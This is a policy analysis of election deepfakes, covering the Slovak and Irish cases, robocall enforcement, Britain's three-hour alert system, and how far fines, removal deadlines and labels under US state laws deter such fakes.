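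Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation settled the League of Women Voters' lawsuit in a deal that the court approved on 29 May 2025, according to Free Speech For People's *Court-Approved Settlement Resolves League of Women Voters' Robocall Lawsuit* (2025). The League reports that the companies acknowledged that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters" and promised a plan to prevent similar calls.

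These companies control which calls get through, and two of the promised changes could stop fake calls before a vote. A provider that knows its customers can ask why a consultant needs thousands of calls two days before an election, and one that checks caller numbers can refuse to send calls that show someone else's number. These checks would delay honest campaigns, which also order large numbers of calls at short notice just before a vote. They would not stop a fake sent through social media.

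The FCC has since excluded providers from the phone network on a much larger scale. It keeps a Robocall Mitigation Database of voice providers, and when it removes one, other companies must stop accepting that provider's calls. On 13 November 2026, the FCC removed eight providers that had ignored repeated requests to help trace suspected illegal calls, as Keith (2026) reports in *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*. Providers must answer such requests within 24 hours, and other companies had two days to block the eight. The agency says it has removed more than 1,400 companies since January 2025.

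Removal takes effect in days and does not depend on the Justice Department winning a trial years later. It is also harsher than a modest fine, because a provider loses all its business and not only the profit from the bad calls. But any lawful customers lose their service too. The total of 1,400 is a poor measure of success, because it does not show how many of the companies had carried fraudulent calls or how many of their owners have returned under another name. Removal on two days' notice would not have stopped Kramer's calls, which were over in an hour.

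## Slovakia 2023 and Ireland 2025: fakes released days before the vote

Investigators found Steve Kramer within weeks because phone calls leave billing records. Two other late-campaign deepfakes spread through social media and left no such records. In Slovakia in 2023, a fake recording seemed to capture a party leader discussing election fraud. In Ireland in 2025, a fake video seemed to show a presidential candidate withdrawing from the race. Both came out about two days before the vote, and it is not publicly known who made either one.

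The Slovak party leader lost, and some commentators concluded that a deepfake had swung the election. The Irish candidate won. We can't tell from either result whether such a fake is worth making, because whoever makes it has to decide before anyone votes.

### A conversation that never happened

On Thursday 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a video of two minutes and 13 seconds began to spread online. It showed still photographs of Michal Šimečka, who led the pro-Western party Progressive Slovakia, and Monika Tódová, an investigative reporter at the newspaper Denník N. AI imitations of their voices discussed buying votes in Roma settlements and rewarding Tódová for her help. The sound was poor, so the video had subtitles.

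According to The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023), Tódová at first thought nobody could believe the fake. She began to take it seriously when friends told her that their college-educated colleagues had believed it, and when well-known people shared it.

*Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) traced how the video spread. At 12:05 p.m. Štefan Harabin, a former president of the Supreme Court with pro-Kremlin views, forwarded it to his public Telegram channel. He had received it from a hidden private account called "Gabika Ha", and it could not be traced further back. Harabin had forwarded posts from the same account 27 times before. He said he did not remember sharing the recording.

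His Telegram post drew about 13,000 views. Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, put the video on his two personal Facebook accounts at about 3 p.m., and those posts drew about 50,000 views. Robert Barca of the news agency AFP, which fact-checks Slovak posts for Facebook's owner, Meta, counted more than 100,000 views on Facebook and another 30,000 on one Instagram post. These figures leave out chain emails and private groups, and one person can account for several views.

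A case study by IPI, the International Press Institute, gives the timing of the main events that day.

| Time | Event | Time since Harabin's post |
|---|---|---|
| 10:04 a.m. | Someone creates the video file, according to its metadata | – |
| 12:05 p.m. | Harabin posts it on Telegram | 0 |
| 3:05 p.m. | Marček posts it on Facebook | 3 hours |
| 3:58 p.m. | Denník N says it is a hoax | 3 hours 53 minutes |
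| 4:41 p.m. | Police warn of manipulated recordings | 4 hours 36 minutes |
| 9:51 p.m. | AFP publishes a detailed analysis | 9 hours 46 minutes |

Slovakia's media regulator asked the platforms to block or label the recording. The Dial reports that TikTok acted first and that Meta had begun blocking posts by late evening. But Marček's posts were still on Facebook in November, labeled as false, and the video also stayed on Telegram.

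### How the silence period affected replies

The recording came out during Slovakia's election silence period, when the law bans campaigning for the last 48 hours before a vote. According to The Dial, the media and the government could not publish specific statements about the fake, and officials could say only that it concerned the leader of one of the parties. The police warned people to beware of AI-generated recordings without saying which one they meant.

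The ban did not stop all replies. Denník N called the recording a hoax 53 minutes after Marček's Facebook post, and AFP explained that evening why it was probably artificial. But the ban seems to have made replies fewer and vaguer, especially from officials, when voters might have wanted a plain statement from someone they trusted.

It also restrained newspapers and ministries more than an anonymous Telegram account, which did not have to worry about breaking the law. On the morning the recording appeared, Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of trying to secure victory for Progressive Slovakia through bribery and intimidation. The next evening, Russian state television broadcast an interview in which Harabin said there were many signs of a rigged election. Daniel Milo, who then ran the Slovak interior ministry's centre against hybrid threats, saw similarities between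 the Russian statement and the recording but said he could not prove a connection.

A silence period therefore makes a late fake more valuable by weakening the reply to it. Lawmakers could allow statements that a particular recording is false, but candidates might then use the exception to dismiss genuine recordings. Limiting the exception to an election authority or an accredited fact-checker would reduce that risk but slow the reply, since AFP's full analysis took about six hours.

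### Why a larger fine would not help

Tódová filed a criminal complaint for defamation and harm to the rights of others, as IPI's *Deepfake audio of Denník N journalist offers worrying example of AI abuse* reports. On 9 January 2024, a prosecutor refused to investigate. Tódová said the prosecutor cited the lack of a recognisable criminal offence.

In an update dated 6 March 2024, Women Press Freedom's *Deepfake Audio Clip Aims to Manipulate Voters and Discredit Journalist Monika Tódová* (2023) reports that the prosecutor was investigating after all and that Tódová had testified that day. It describes the creator as unknown. IPI's case study, which covers Slovak politics until August 2024, mentions no charges.

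The prosecutor's first answer shows that finding the author may not be enough to punish them. If making the recording broke no law, even someone who openly claimed it would face no penalty. If it did break the law, the state still has to identify the person behind the hidden account. Josef Šlerka, a data analyst who examined the video, said that investigators can trace material shared by a Telegram group but cannot learn more when it comes from a hidden personal profile.

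Suppose a fake is worth $200,000 to its maker, who thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever paying a fine. Even if the fine were due immediately, it would have to be $200 million to deter them, which few people could pay.

One unsolved case can't show how likely someone who makes a fake is to be caught. Investigators might trace the next person through a payment, a careless message or an accomplice, as happened with Kramer. But Kramer apparently believed that nobody could trace his call, and someone who uses a hidden account has more reason to think they can't be traced.

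### Ireland: almost 12 hours on Facebook

In October 2025, Catherine Connolly was the favourite to win Ireland's presidential election. A poll published eight days before the vote put her on 38%, against 20% for her nearest rival, Heather Humphreys. Then a Facebook account called "RTÉ News AI" posted a video made to look like a news bulletin from RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster.

An AI version of an RTÉ newsreader announced that Connolly had withdrawn. A fake Connolly confirmed it "with great regret", and a member of an invented crowd called out "No, Catherine." A fake version of RTÉ's political correspondent then said that Friday's vote had been cancelled and that Humphreys would become president automatically.

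The video stayed up for almost 12 hours, according to The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025). In that time it drew almost 30,000 views on Facebook, and people shared it nearly 200 times. Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'* reports that it also had tens of thousands of views on X. Other videos from the account had stayed online for days, and its videos had nearly 200,000 views in total, according to The Irish Post.

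Meta removed the account on the Wednesday, two days before the vote. The Irish Times says this followed an inquiry from another newspaper, the Irish Independent, while the Irish Examiner says Ireland's Electoral Commission had raised concerns, and both could be true. Ireland's media regulator also contacted Meta, but its role was to check whether the company was complying with the European Union's Digital Services Act, not to ask it to remove the video.

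The head of the Electoral Commission, Art O'Leary, told a parliamentary committee the following month that "we caught it within minutes of it appearing online". RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'* quotes him as being happy with the speed of the response. His account is hard to reconcile with the post's 12 hours on Facebook. He may have meant another copy, but if the commission did see the original post within minutes, nearly all the delay came after an official body knew about it.

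Early reports did not name anyone behind the account. O'Leary said of election fakes in general that "we don't know where it's coming from". Connolly called the video a "disgraceful attempt to mislead voters" and complained to regulators, according to the OECD's *AI Deepfake Video Disrupts Irish Presidential Election* (2025).

Connolly won, and with a lead of 18 points she would probably have won even if the video had kept several thousand supporters at home. The video was also much easier to refute than the Slovak recording, because Connolly only had to say that she was still running, and journalists could report this freely. Šimečka and Tódová had to deny having had a private conversation, and they could not produce a real recording to disprove the fake because there had been no conversation to record.

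### Did the recording decide the Slovak election?

Robert Fico's party, Smer, which opposed military aid to Ukraine, won almost 23% of the vote. Progressive Slovakia came second with just under 18%. The Dial ran its article under a line saying that a digitally altered video "swung" the election, but the article says that nobody can definitively measure the effect. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that the recording played a key role in getting disenchanted voters to turn out, but calls its analysis speculative because data were lacking.

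De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, call the idea that a deepfake swung the election "reductive". They point to years of pro-Russian disinformation, sympathy for Russia dating from the 19th century, and fatigue with the war in Ukraine. Trust in institutions was also very low. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation. Fico's message already had a large audience when the recording came out.

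Much of the suspicion came from exit polls that showed Šimečka ahead. De Nadal and Jančárik suggest that distrustful Fico supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters. The recording also cannot explain why the count differed from the exit polls, because exit pollsters question people who have just voted, and their figures would already include any votes it had changed.

The result was also in line with earlier forecasts. A Russian state television report on the eve of the vote, which IPI transcribed, cited predictions of 18% to 25% for Smer and 15% to 20% for Progressive Slovakia, and both parties finished inside those ranges. About 3 million people voted, so Smer's lead was roughly 150,000 votes. The fake had fewer recorded views than that on Facebook and Instagram combined, and many of those viewers would already have disliked Šimečka.

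A smaller effect could still have mattered, because Fico needed partners to govern. In June 2024, 78 members of his three-party coalition voted to dissolve the public broadcaster, only two more than a majority in the 150-seat parliament. A shift of a few seats might have made that coalition impossible. De Nadal and Jančárik do not measure the recording's effect, but they warn against assuming it was trivial, since much of its audience may have been in private channels. The evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that the fake put Fico in first place, but it does not rule out a smaller effect.

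### The benefit that counts is the one the author expects

Someone who releases a fake has to guess what it will achieve, so deterrence depends on the benefit they expect. A fake that fails can be just as hard to deter as one that works.

Suppose that in the invented campaign for a $10 million governorship, the clip would actually raise the chance of winning by only 0.02 percentage points, making it worth $2,000. A consultant who knew this would not use it, because they would expect to lose about $2,720 to the fine. A consultant who expected the clip to add 2 points would value it at $200,000 and go ahead.

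Exaggerated accounts of what deepfakes can do may therefore encourage people to make them. Someone who reads that a cheap recording swung a national election will expect more from a similar fake than someone who reads De Nadal and Jančárik's paper would. Nobody knows how many people such stories have influenced, but the risk is a good reason to be careful with headlines.

People who release these fakes may not be trying to change who wins. It is hard to see how the Irish video could have made Humphreys president, but whoever ran the account may have wanted attention, and got plenty of it. In Slovakia, a survey found that up to 54% of voters feared election fraud, and a recording that seemed to confirm their fears could damage trust in the result whoever won. Milo's working hypothesis was that Russia might have been behind the recording. A foreign intelligence service trying to damage that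 trust would not need to change any votes, and a Slovak fine would not deter it.

### Why have there been so few?

*The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) argues that the wave of political deepfakes many people expected in 2024, when more than half the world's population lived in places holding major elections, did not arrive. There is no documented case of a deepfake video decisively changing the outcome of that year's national elections in the United States, India, Indonesia or the United Kingdom, or of the European Union elections. Fakes appeared, but journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users exposed most of them. Far more harm came from fraud and fake sexual images.

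Raza limits the claim to video and treats the Slovak recording as the most-cited possible counterexample. Ballots are secret, so a fake that changed a close result might never be documented. The finding is therefore better evidence that such fakes were uncommon than that they were harmless.

One explanation is that campaigns had too much to lose. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the two countries' 2024 elections. In Taiwan they spoke to fact-checkers, officials and others who work against manipulation. In India they also spoke to people who make political content, including consultants and influencers.

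The Indian creators used AI a great deal but often made it obvious, which they said reduced their legal and reputational risks. One consultant had made an image of a candidate look like a cartoon, because supporters did not care whether it was real as long as they got the message. An influencer had become more careful about facts after an arrest, and the founder of an AI company had started putting visible watermarks on his work. Balram Vishwakarma, who runs a social media marketing firm, said his industry was small and if people caught him doing something shady, "I won't get work afterward."

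Loss of work can be a much stronger penalty than a fine. Suppose a consultant earns $100,000 a year and expects to work for ten more years. At a discount rate of 5%, that income is worth about $772,000 today. If the chance of exposure is 80% and exposure would end the consultant's career, the expected loss is about $618,000, roughly three times what the fake is worth in the invented campaign. This penalty doesn't require a court to convict anyone or an agency to collect money, and it applies even to a consultant with no savings, because the loss is future income.

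But the penalty still applies only if the person responsible is found. If the chance of that falls to 8%, the expected loss is about $62,000, and the fake becomes profitable again. Daepp and colleagues found the same limit in practice, as legal and reputational risks restrained people with a known name or a lasting online identity but did little to restrain foreign groups or people using disposable accounts.

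Companies can make users easier to identify at little cost. Indian fact-checkers told the researchers that use of ElevenLabs, the voice-cloning software behind the fake Biden call, dropped off when the company introduced a fee of about $1 a month. The sum was trivial, but paying it linked users to an identifiable account. The fee probably deters amateurs more than professionals, because determined users can switch to software that runs on their own computers.

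A consultant who had made a deceptive fake would have good reason not to tell an interviewer, which weakens the interview evidence. The team also interviewed no creators in Taiwan, so its conclusion that the law probably restrained people there is partly an inference. Concern for reputation does not deter everyone who has one to lose. The Dial reports that Poland's main opposition party used a deepfake of the prime minister in a broadcast before the October 2023 election.

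Daepp and colleagues found that the few deceptive fakes they saw mostly appeared when people's views were changing quickly, such as during border clashes and media blackouts before a vote. A fake also needed someone credible to spread it, which put that person at risk. In Slovakia, the people who spread the recording were well known, though its author was not. Marček's posts accounted for about half of the recording's counted Facebook views.

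If sharing a fake were penalised, there would at least be someone to punish. But people also share false things that they believe are true. Marček wrote that he had no doubt the recording was real, and later said that he receives about 300 messages and chooses what he likes. De Nadal and Jančárik warn that politicians may spread a deepfake while claiming to believe it is real. Punishing only people who leave a fake up after a clear notice would better protect those who make honest mistakes, but the notice might come late. On 28 September, AFP's analysis came nearly seven hours after Marček's post.

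### How much does fast removal achieve?

If nobody can find the author, the remaining option is to reduce the benefit. How far removal does this depends on how quickly people see the clip. A simple assumption is that views decline at a steady rate, so that half of all the views a clip would ever get come in the first h hours, half of the rest in the next h hours, and so on. Removing every copy after t hours then prevents this share of the views:

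share prevented = 2^(−t/h)

The number h is the clip's half-life. If it is three hours, removing the clip after three hours prevents half the views, and removing it after six prevents a quarter. The table shows how these shares change with other half-lives.

| Time of removal | Half-life of 1 hour | Half-life of 3 hours | Half-life of 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 79% | 94% |
| 3 hours | 13% | 50% | 84% |
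| 6 hours | 2% | 25% | 71% |
| 12 hours | Less than 0.1% | 6% | 50% |

If the Irish video's hourly views halved every three hours, removing it after 12 hours would have prevented only 6% of its views, or about 2,000. If they halved every 12 hours, removing it then would have prevented 30,000. The published figures for both fakes are totals rather than hourly counts, so they cannot be used to tell which rate is closer to the truth.

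The Slovak case shows one way the curve can be wrong. When Marček posted the recording on Facebook, it had been on Harabin's public channel for three hours. That channel's 13,000 views, some of them after Marček's post, were about 9% of the roughly 143,000 recorded on Telegram, Facebook and Instagram. Unless many people had already seen it elsewhere, removing every copy at three hours would have prevented more than 90% of the recorded views, rather than the half that the curve predicts.

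Each new post to a large audience starts another round of spread. Early removal is therefore more valuable, but taking down one copy may achieve little. Ján Hargaš, who handled disinformation for Progressive Slovakia, said that when one platform blocked a video, it kept circulating on another. "The damage is done within a few hours; the reaction takes days," he told IPI's researchers.

Removal by itself has to be extremely fast to deter anyone. Suppose the clip in the invented campaign has a half-life of three hours and its benefit is proportional to its views. With the $10,000 fine, a platform would have to remove every copy in under four minutes to make the fake unprofitable. With a $100,000 fine, it would have about 38 minutes. If the clip's maker expects never to be found and spends $150 on it, as Kramer did on his, the platform would have about 12 seconds.

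Only automatic blocking could work that fast. Meta says it typically removes deepfakes within seconds, according to The Irish Post, but the Irish video got through. Slower removal still protects voters, so preventing half the views of a fake is worth doing even if its author would have released it anyway.

### Britain's three-hour alerts

The United Kingdom's Electoral Commission, which oversees elections and regulates campaign spending, is building a system to alert candidates to significant deepfakes of them within three hours of posting. *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026) reports that the commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, chose that limit "because that's the sort of time for it to go viral". The limit is a practical judgment, not a measurement of how quickly deepfakes spread.

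Rangarajan calls the approach "perpetrator neutral". Finding the people behind a fake usually takes weeks or months, if it is possible, so the commission focuses on warning people who can respond before the vote. Rangarajan gave the Connolly video as an example of what it wants to catch. The commission does not intend to judge ordinary disputes between candidates, but a false announcement that an election has been cancelled interferes with the election itself.

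The commission tested the system during local elections in May 2026. AI software examined about 3 million posts and flagged 147. Staff looked at each flagged post and found ten seriously misleading, which the commission referred to social media companies or the police. Rangarajan said that none had much effect.

The ten posts fit Raza's view that political deepfakes are still uncommon, although local elections are a less tempting target than a general election and nobody knows how many fakes the software missed. People need to check the software's results. If platforms had removed everything it flagged, 137 of the removals, about 93%, would have been posts that staff did not think serious enough to refer. Checking also takes time, and a three-hour delay is long in the last hours of a campaign.

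Legal deadlines in Brazil and South Korea force removal within hours, but an alert does not itself remove anything. If the alert came three hours after a clip was posted and the platform took another 12 hours to remove it, removal would prevent only about 3% of the views of a clip with a three-hour half-life. The candidate could reply much sooner. A denial can also reach people who have already seen the fake, which removal cannot do, but it helps most when the claim is easy to check. Connolly could show at once that she was still a candidate, but Šimečka would have found it as hard to prove his innocence after three hours as he did after ten.

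## Fixed fines in American state law and the 2026 midterms

Britain's alerts carry no penalty, but most American states have passed laws that penalize people who make or spread election deepfakes, usually with a fixed fine. The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first big test of these laws. By early December, there was no known fine or conviction under any of them over a midterm advertisement.

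### Labels in 28 states, bans in three

California and Texas passed the first election-deepfake laws in 2019, and most other states followed in 2024 or later. The Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026) reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with such laws in June 2026. In 28 of them, a campaign may publish a deepfake of an opponent if it includes a notice that AI made or altered it. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas ban certain deepfakes even with a notice. Sources differ on Oregon, which MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also lists in that group. The 31 include states whose laws courts have since blocked, such as California.

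Laws with a time limit usually apply only in the last 90 days before an election. Most of the laws exempt obvious parody, news organisations and platforms. The table compares five of them.

| State | When the law applies | Maximum fine | Maximum jail term | Who can act | Can a court order removal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota (ban) | 90 days before a party's nominating convention, and once absentee voting has begun | $1,000 for an ordinary first offence; $10,000 for a repeat within five years | 90 days; five years for a repeat | Prosecutors, the person shown, an injured candidate | Yes |
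| Texas (ban) | 30 days before an election | $4,000 | One year | Prosecutors | The deepfake provision has no procedure for it |
| Maryland (ban) | When the maker intends, for example, to influence a vote | $5,000 | Five years | Prosecutors; the state elections administrator for removal | Yes, for misinformation about voting, but not from sites hosting other people's posts |
| Louisiana (label) | Ads for or against state and local candidates | $2,000 | Two years | Local district attorneys | Labelled ads may stay up |
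| Colorado (label) | 60 days before a primary, 90 days before a general election | Set by a hearing officer | None | Anyone can complain; the candidate shown can sue | Yes, if the candidate sues |

Minnesota set its fines and jail terms in 2023. Texas made the offence a Class A misdemeanour in 2019, punishable by a fine of up to $4,000 and up to one year in jail.

Several of these laws require more proof than the table shows. In Louisiana, the criminal penalty applies only if the unlabelled ad damages a candidate's reputation or deceives voters, which makes it partly a harm-based sanction. The law does not protect candidates for Congress. In Maryland, prosecutors must show actual or intended harm to a voter or ballot petition, but the law does not define that harm, and misleading people about a candidate is not automatically enough. A Colorado candidate who sues must prove "actual malice",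 roughly that the defendant knew the clip was deceptive or did not care. This must be shown by clear and convincing evidence, according to a summary of the Colorado General Assembly's *HB1147* (2024). These requirements protect honest speakers but also lower the chance that a wrongdoer is penalised.

The number of people who can bring a case matters too. *To Craft Effective State Laws on Deepfakes and Elections, Mind the Details* (Goldberg, 2025) contrasts Indiana, where only the affected candidate can bring a case, with New Mexico, where the attorney general, local prosecutors, the person shown in the deepfake and groups representing voters can all do so. Candidates for local office often cannot afford a lawyer, and few reporters cover their races. Goldberg therefore wants every state to let city and county prosecutors bring cases.

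### Minnesota can take away the office

Minnesota's fine for a first offence is among the smallest in the table, but the state added a much heavier penalty in 2024. A court that finds a candidate guilty must also declare the nomination or office forfeited, as Stangl (2024) explained to the state senate in *S.F. No. 3550*. The Minnesota House bill text extends forfeiture to offences that someone else commits with the candidate's "knowledge, consent, or connivance". A convicted candidate for state or local office also cannot later be appointed to that office, according to FindLaw's *Use of deep fake technology to influence an election*.

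In the hypothetical campaign for governor, the candidates are level, and the fake raises one candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 52%. Suppose a winner who used the fake has a probability p of immediately forfeiting the office. The candidate's chance of winning and keeping it is then 52% × (1 − p), which falls below 50% when p is above about 3.8%. Forfeiture is a strong threat because it takes away the whole office, including the 50% chance the candidate had without cheating. If the conviction came halfway through the term, p would have to exceed about 7.7%.

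The threat of losing office has no effect on a candidate who loses the election, and little on a political committee that works independently. If such a committee makes a fake without telling the candidate it supports, the candidate keeps the office because there is no knowledge or consent to prove.

### When a fine is a price

By early September 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified at least 164 ads from the 2026 campaigns that used AI. The Kansas Press Association reports that nearly $80 million had been spent on them. That is an average of about $488,000 each, though a few heavily broadcast ads probably account for much of the total. A $1,000 fine would add 0.2% to the cost of an ad at that average, a $5,000 fine 1%, and a $10,000 fine 2%.

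The fines are very small compared with total spending on a race. Spending on a single Wisconsin Supreme Court seat passed $100 million in 2025, and a $10,000 fine is 0.01 percent of that amount.

Suppose a campaign is choosing between labelled and unlabelled versions of the same $488,000 ad. The fine for leaving off the label is fixed at $10,000, so the campaign can budget for it in advance. Even if the campaign is certain to pay, leaving off the label makes sense if doing so makes the ad more than about 2% more effective. If the chance of paying is 30%, an improvement of more than about 0.6% is enough.

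A campaign can treat a fine as a budgeted expense when it knows the maximum in advance, can pay from donations and fears no other consequence. It can't budget for a jail term or the loss of office in the same way. A fine that is large for the person paying it is also hard to budget for, so fixed fines burden the smallest campaigns most.

How officials count violations may matter more than the size of the fine in the statute. Wisconsin's 2024 law allows a fine of up to $1,000 per violation. A campaign could ignore that if officials treated an ad as one violation, but if they counted each of 500 broadcasts separately, the maximum would be $500,000, more than the average AI ad costs.

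Long before deepfakes, campaigns were paying small fines years after the elections they concerned. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces federal campaign-finance law, fined Barack Obama's 2008 presidential campaign $375,000 for reporting violations, including failures to report large donations received in the last days before the vote within the required 48 hours. The fine became public in January 2013, more than four years after the election, when Obama had already won a second term. It was one of the largest the commission had imposed on a presidential campaign, but it came to about 0.05% of the roughly $750 million the campaign had raised. There is no reason to think these paperwork failures changed the result, but a campaign that wanted to hide a late donation could learn from the case how much it might be fined and when.

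### What happened in the 2026 midterms

Five disputes over AI advertising show how far the law got before polling day.

| Dispute | Complaint or demand | Known result by 3 November | Known result by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota: Peggy Flanagan and North Star Dawn PAC | Public criticism, reported 4 June | None | None |
| Colorado: Cathy Kipp and the Independence Institute | Complaint to the state, 5 August | State officials took up the case | Hearing officer dismissed it |
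| North Carolina: Jessica Bichler and Michael Lee | Cease-and-desist letter, August | None | None |
| Texas: Vikki Goodwin and Dan Patrick | Criminal complaint, September | Patrick's campaign removed the ads | No charge |
| Wisconsin: Rebecca Cooke and Derrick Van Orden | Cease-and-desist letter, 30 September; ethics complaint, October | None | None |

In Wisconsin, Van Orden, a Republican member of Congress, posted AI videos of Cooke, his Democratic challenger, on his own X account, so it was clear who was responsible. In one from 4 August, a fake Cooke says she is running to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible". Lehr (2026), in *Cooke Campaign Demands Van Orden Stop Using AI Deepfake Attack Ads*, reports that Cooke's lawyers called this "pure fiction" and accused Van Orden of defamation. Their letter came 57 days after the video. Van Orden responded with another AI video,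 in which a red duck shouts "Cease and desist!"

Wisconsin's deepfake law did not cover the earlier posts because they did not count as advertisements, according to Focal News' *Wisconsin ethics panel receives complaint over AI image* (2026). Then a Van Orden campaign account posted an ad for a debate on 20 October that, Cooke's campaign says, contained an AI image of her. An Eau Claire resident complained to the Wisconsin Ethics Commission. Van Orden's spokesperson called the complaint a "cheap publicity stunt", and no ruling has been reported. Even a quick ruling against the ad would have brought a fine of at most $1,000 per violation, and it would not have applied to the August video.

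The Minnesota ad shows how a ban that applies only during set periods can leave a gap. The ad came from North Star Dawn PAC, a political action committee, which is a group that raises money to influence elections. *Flanagan criticizes attack ad which claims include an AI deepfake* (Selvig, 2026) reported on 4 June that the ad used a manipulated photo of Flanagan, the state's lieutenant governor, who was running for the U.S. Senate. Absentee voting for the August primary did not begin until 26 June, so on the day of the report the ban could have applied only if a party's nominating convention was due within the next 90 days. Prosecutors would also have had to show that the photo was realistic enough to fool a reasonable person.

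A law deters less when people doubt that it will be enforced. Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports that in September, Minnesota's attorney general asked a judge to dismiss X's challenge to the state's deepfake law, arguing that the company had not shown a credible threat of prosecution. That is a normal defence in such a lawsuit, and it concerned a platform rather than the maker of an ad.

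Colorado's complaint got furthest. In June, the Independence Institute, a think tank that opposed a tax measure on the November ballot, published a 45-second video about it. The video showed an AI version of Kipp, a Democratic state senator who sponsored the measure, as a cashier refusing to give a customer change. A small notice reading "AI generated content because who gets a human cashier these days?" appeared for about three seconds. Kipp complained on 5 August, the first day of the 90-day window before the general election.

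The state's Elections Division took up the complaint in September and said the notice was not clear enough. The hearing officer agreed it was too small but dismissed the case because Colorado's law exempts satire and parody. Focal News' *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (2026) reported the dismissal on 25 November, 112 days after Kipp complained. By then, voters had already approved the tax measure. The notice was easy to measure, as the theory of act-based rules would predict, but it was hard to decide whether the video was satire because the law does not define the word. Two other deepfake complaints in the state were still waiting for review.

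Colorado can fine a campaign before an election. In early October, Victor Marx, the Republican candidate for governor, received one of the largest campaign-finance fines in the state's history (Birkeland, 2026, *Victor Marx campaign receives one of the largest fines in state history*). A hearing officer called the scale of the violations "without precedent". Campaign-finance cases often depend on bank records and filings, which are easier to judge than whether something is a joke.

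The Texas complaint may have had some effect without a penalty. The campaign of Patrick, the Republican lieutenant governor, ran AI ads that showed Goodwin, his Democratic opponent, at a football game in a shirt reading "taxes" instead of "Texas". Goodwin filed a criminal complaint in September. The Texas ban covers the last 30 days before an election, a period that would usually be read as starting on 4 October, but Goodwin argued that the 30 days should be counted back from the start of early voting. *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026) reports that the campaign later took down the ads and called them "obvious parody". The campaign may have wanted to avoid prosecution or bad publicity, or it may have finished with the ads. In North Carolina, Bichler had no deepfake law to invoke against Lee, a Republican state senator.

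One decision did arrive in time. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that in September a federal judge stopped Montana from enforcing its law against a political committee's AI ads.

As in Kramer's case, there would be no record of anyone the laws deterred, and some local disputes may have gone unreported. The Wesleyan Media Project found no AI notice on about seven in ten of its 164 ads, but many of those ads may have used AI in ways that no law restricts. The record available to a consultant planning a 2028 campaign so far contains several complaints and no known fine.

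### What a label can deter

A disclosure rule works best when a campaign has a reputation to protect and its clip depends on being believed. Adding the required label makes the clip less deceptive. If the campaign omits the label, an official can often establish the violation without deciding whether the clip's accusation is true.

It is unclear how much a label weakens the clip. The Kansas Press Association article describes two experiments with 7,579 Americans who saw misleading AI-generated images. Labels made people less likely to believe the posts' claims, but a label saying only that AI had made the content had little effect on their willingness to share it or engage with it in other ways. A label therefore removes part of the benefit in the deterrence condition, but that part may be small if the aim is to get attention.

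X automatically labeled Van Orden's attack videos as the work of Grok Imagine, an AI image and video generator, and he kept posting them. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that such ads can work even when viewers know they are fake. Labels also describe only how someone made a clip, not whether its message is true. A campaign can therefore show an opponent voicing a false accusation, add the notice and comply with the disclosure law, though the opponent may still be able to sue for defamation.

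Labels can also hurt honest campaigns. Kuckuk (2025), in testimony to Vermont's legislature for the National Conference of State Legislatures, said that labels have small effects and may hurt the campaigns that use them. Another study found that people rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate. Where enforcement is weak, a campaign that labels a harmless AI-drawn background might therefore lose some trust, while a rival that leaves off the label keeps that trust unless somebody complains.

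A disclosure rule does almost nothing to deter an anonymous author like the one behind the Slovak recording, because leaving off the label only adds another offence that nobody will prosecute.

### Larger fines or narrower offences?

The simplest reform is to raise the fines. Lawmakers could base the fine on what the campaign spent to show the ad, since nobody can measure how much a fake improved a candidate's chances. If the fine were twice that spending, it would be about $976,000 for an average AI ad. With a 30% chance of paying it, the expected penalty would be about $293,000 before accounting for any delay, which is more than the $200,000 that the fake is worth in the invented campaign. Tying fines to spending would also end the advantage that fixed fines give to rich campaigns.

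However, spending is a poor guide to the gain from a fake that spreads for free. Kramer's recording cost $150, and strangers can spread a clip widely without its author buying airtime. A law that ties fines to spending would therefore need a high minimum fine, which again raises the problem of small campaigns and parodists.

A campaign committee also tries to spend all its money by election day, so it may have nothing left to pay a fine that comes later. Making the candidate, the consultant or whoever approved the ad personally liable would deal with this and stop them from treating the fine as an expense for donors to cover. In Maryland and Louisiana, individuals can already face prison.

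Larger penalties would also deter more lawful parody. The Independence Institute had to defend its parody video for months before it won its case, and it might never have published the video if it had risked a $1 million fine or five years in prison.

Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, would change the offence instead. They argue that AI is too hard to define in a statute, because a narrow definition lets a cheat switch to another tool and a broad one covers ordinary photo editing. They want the law to ban specific deceptions, such as impersonating a candidate, inventing an endorsement or lying about when to vote, whether someone uses a cloned voice or hires an actor.

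They would require proof that the person knew the message was false and meant to deceive voters or keep them from voting. The ban would cover only the period just before voting and focus on candidates, campaigns, committees and paid consultants, with protection for parody and news. They prefer a label to a ban where a label would be enough, and they want the same disclosure rules for every ad, however it was made.

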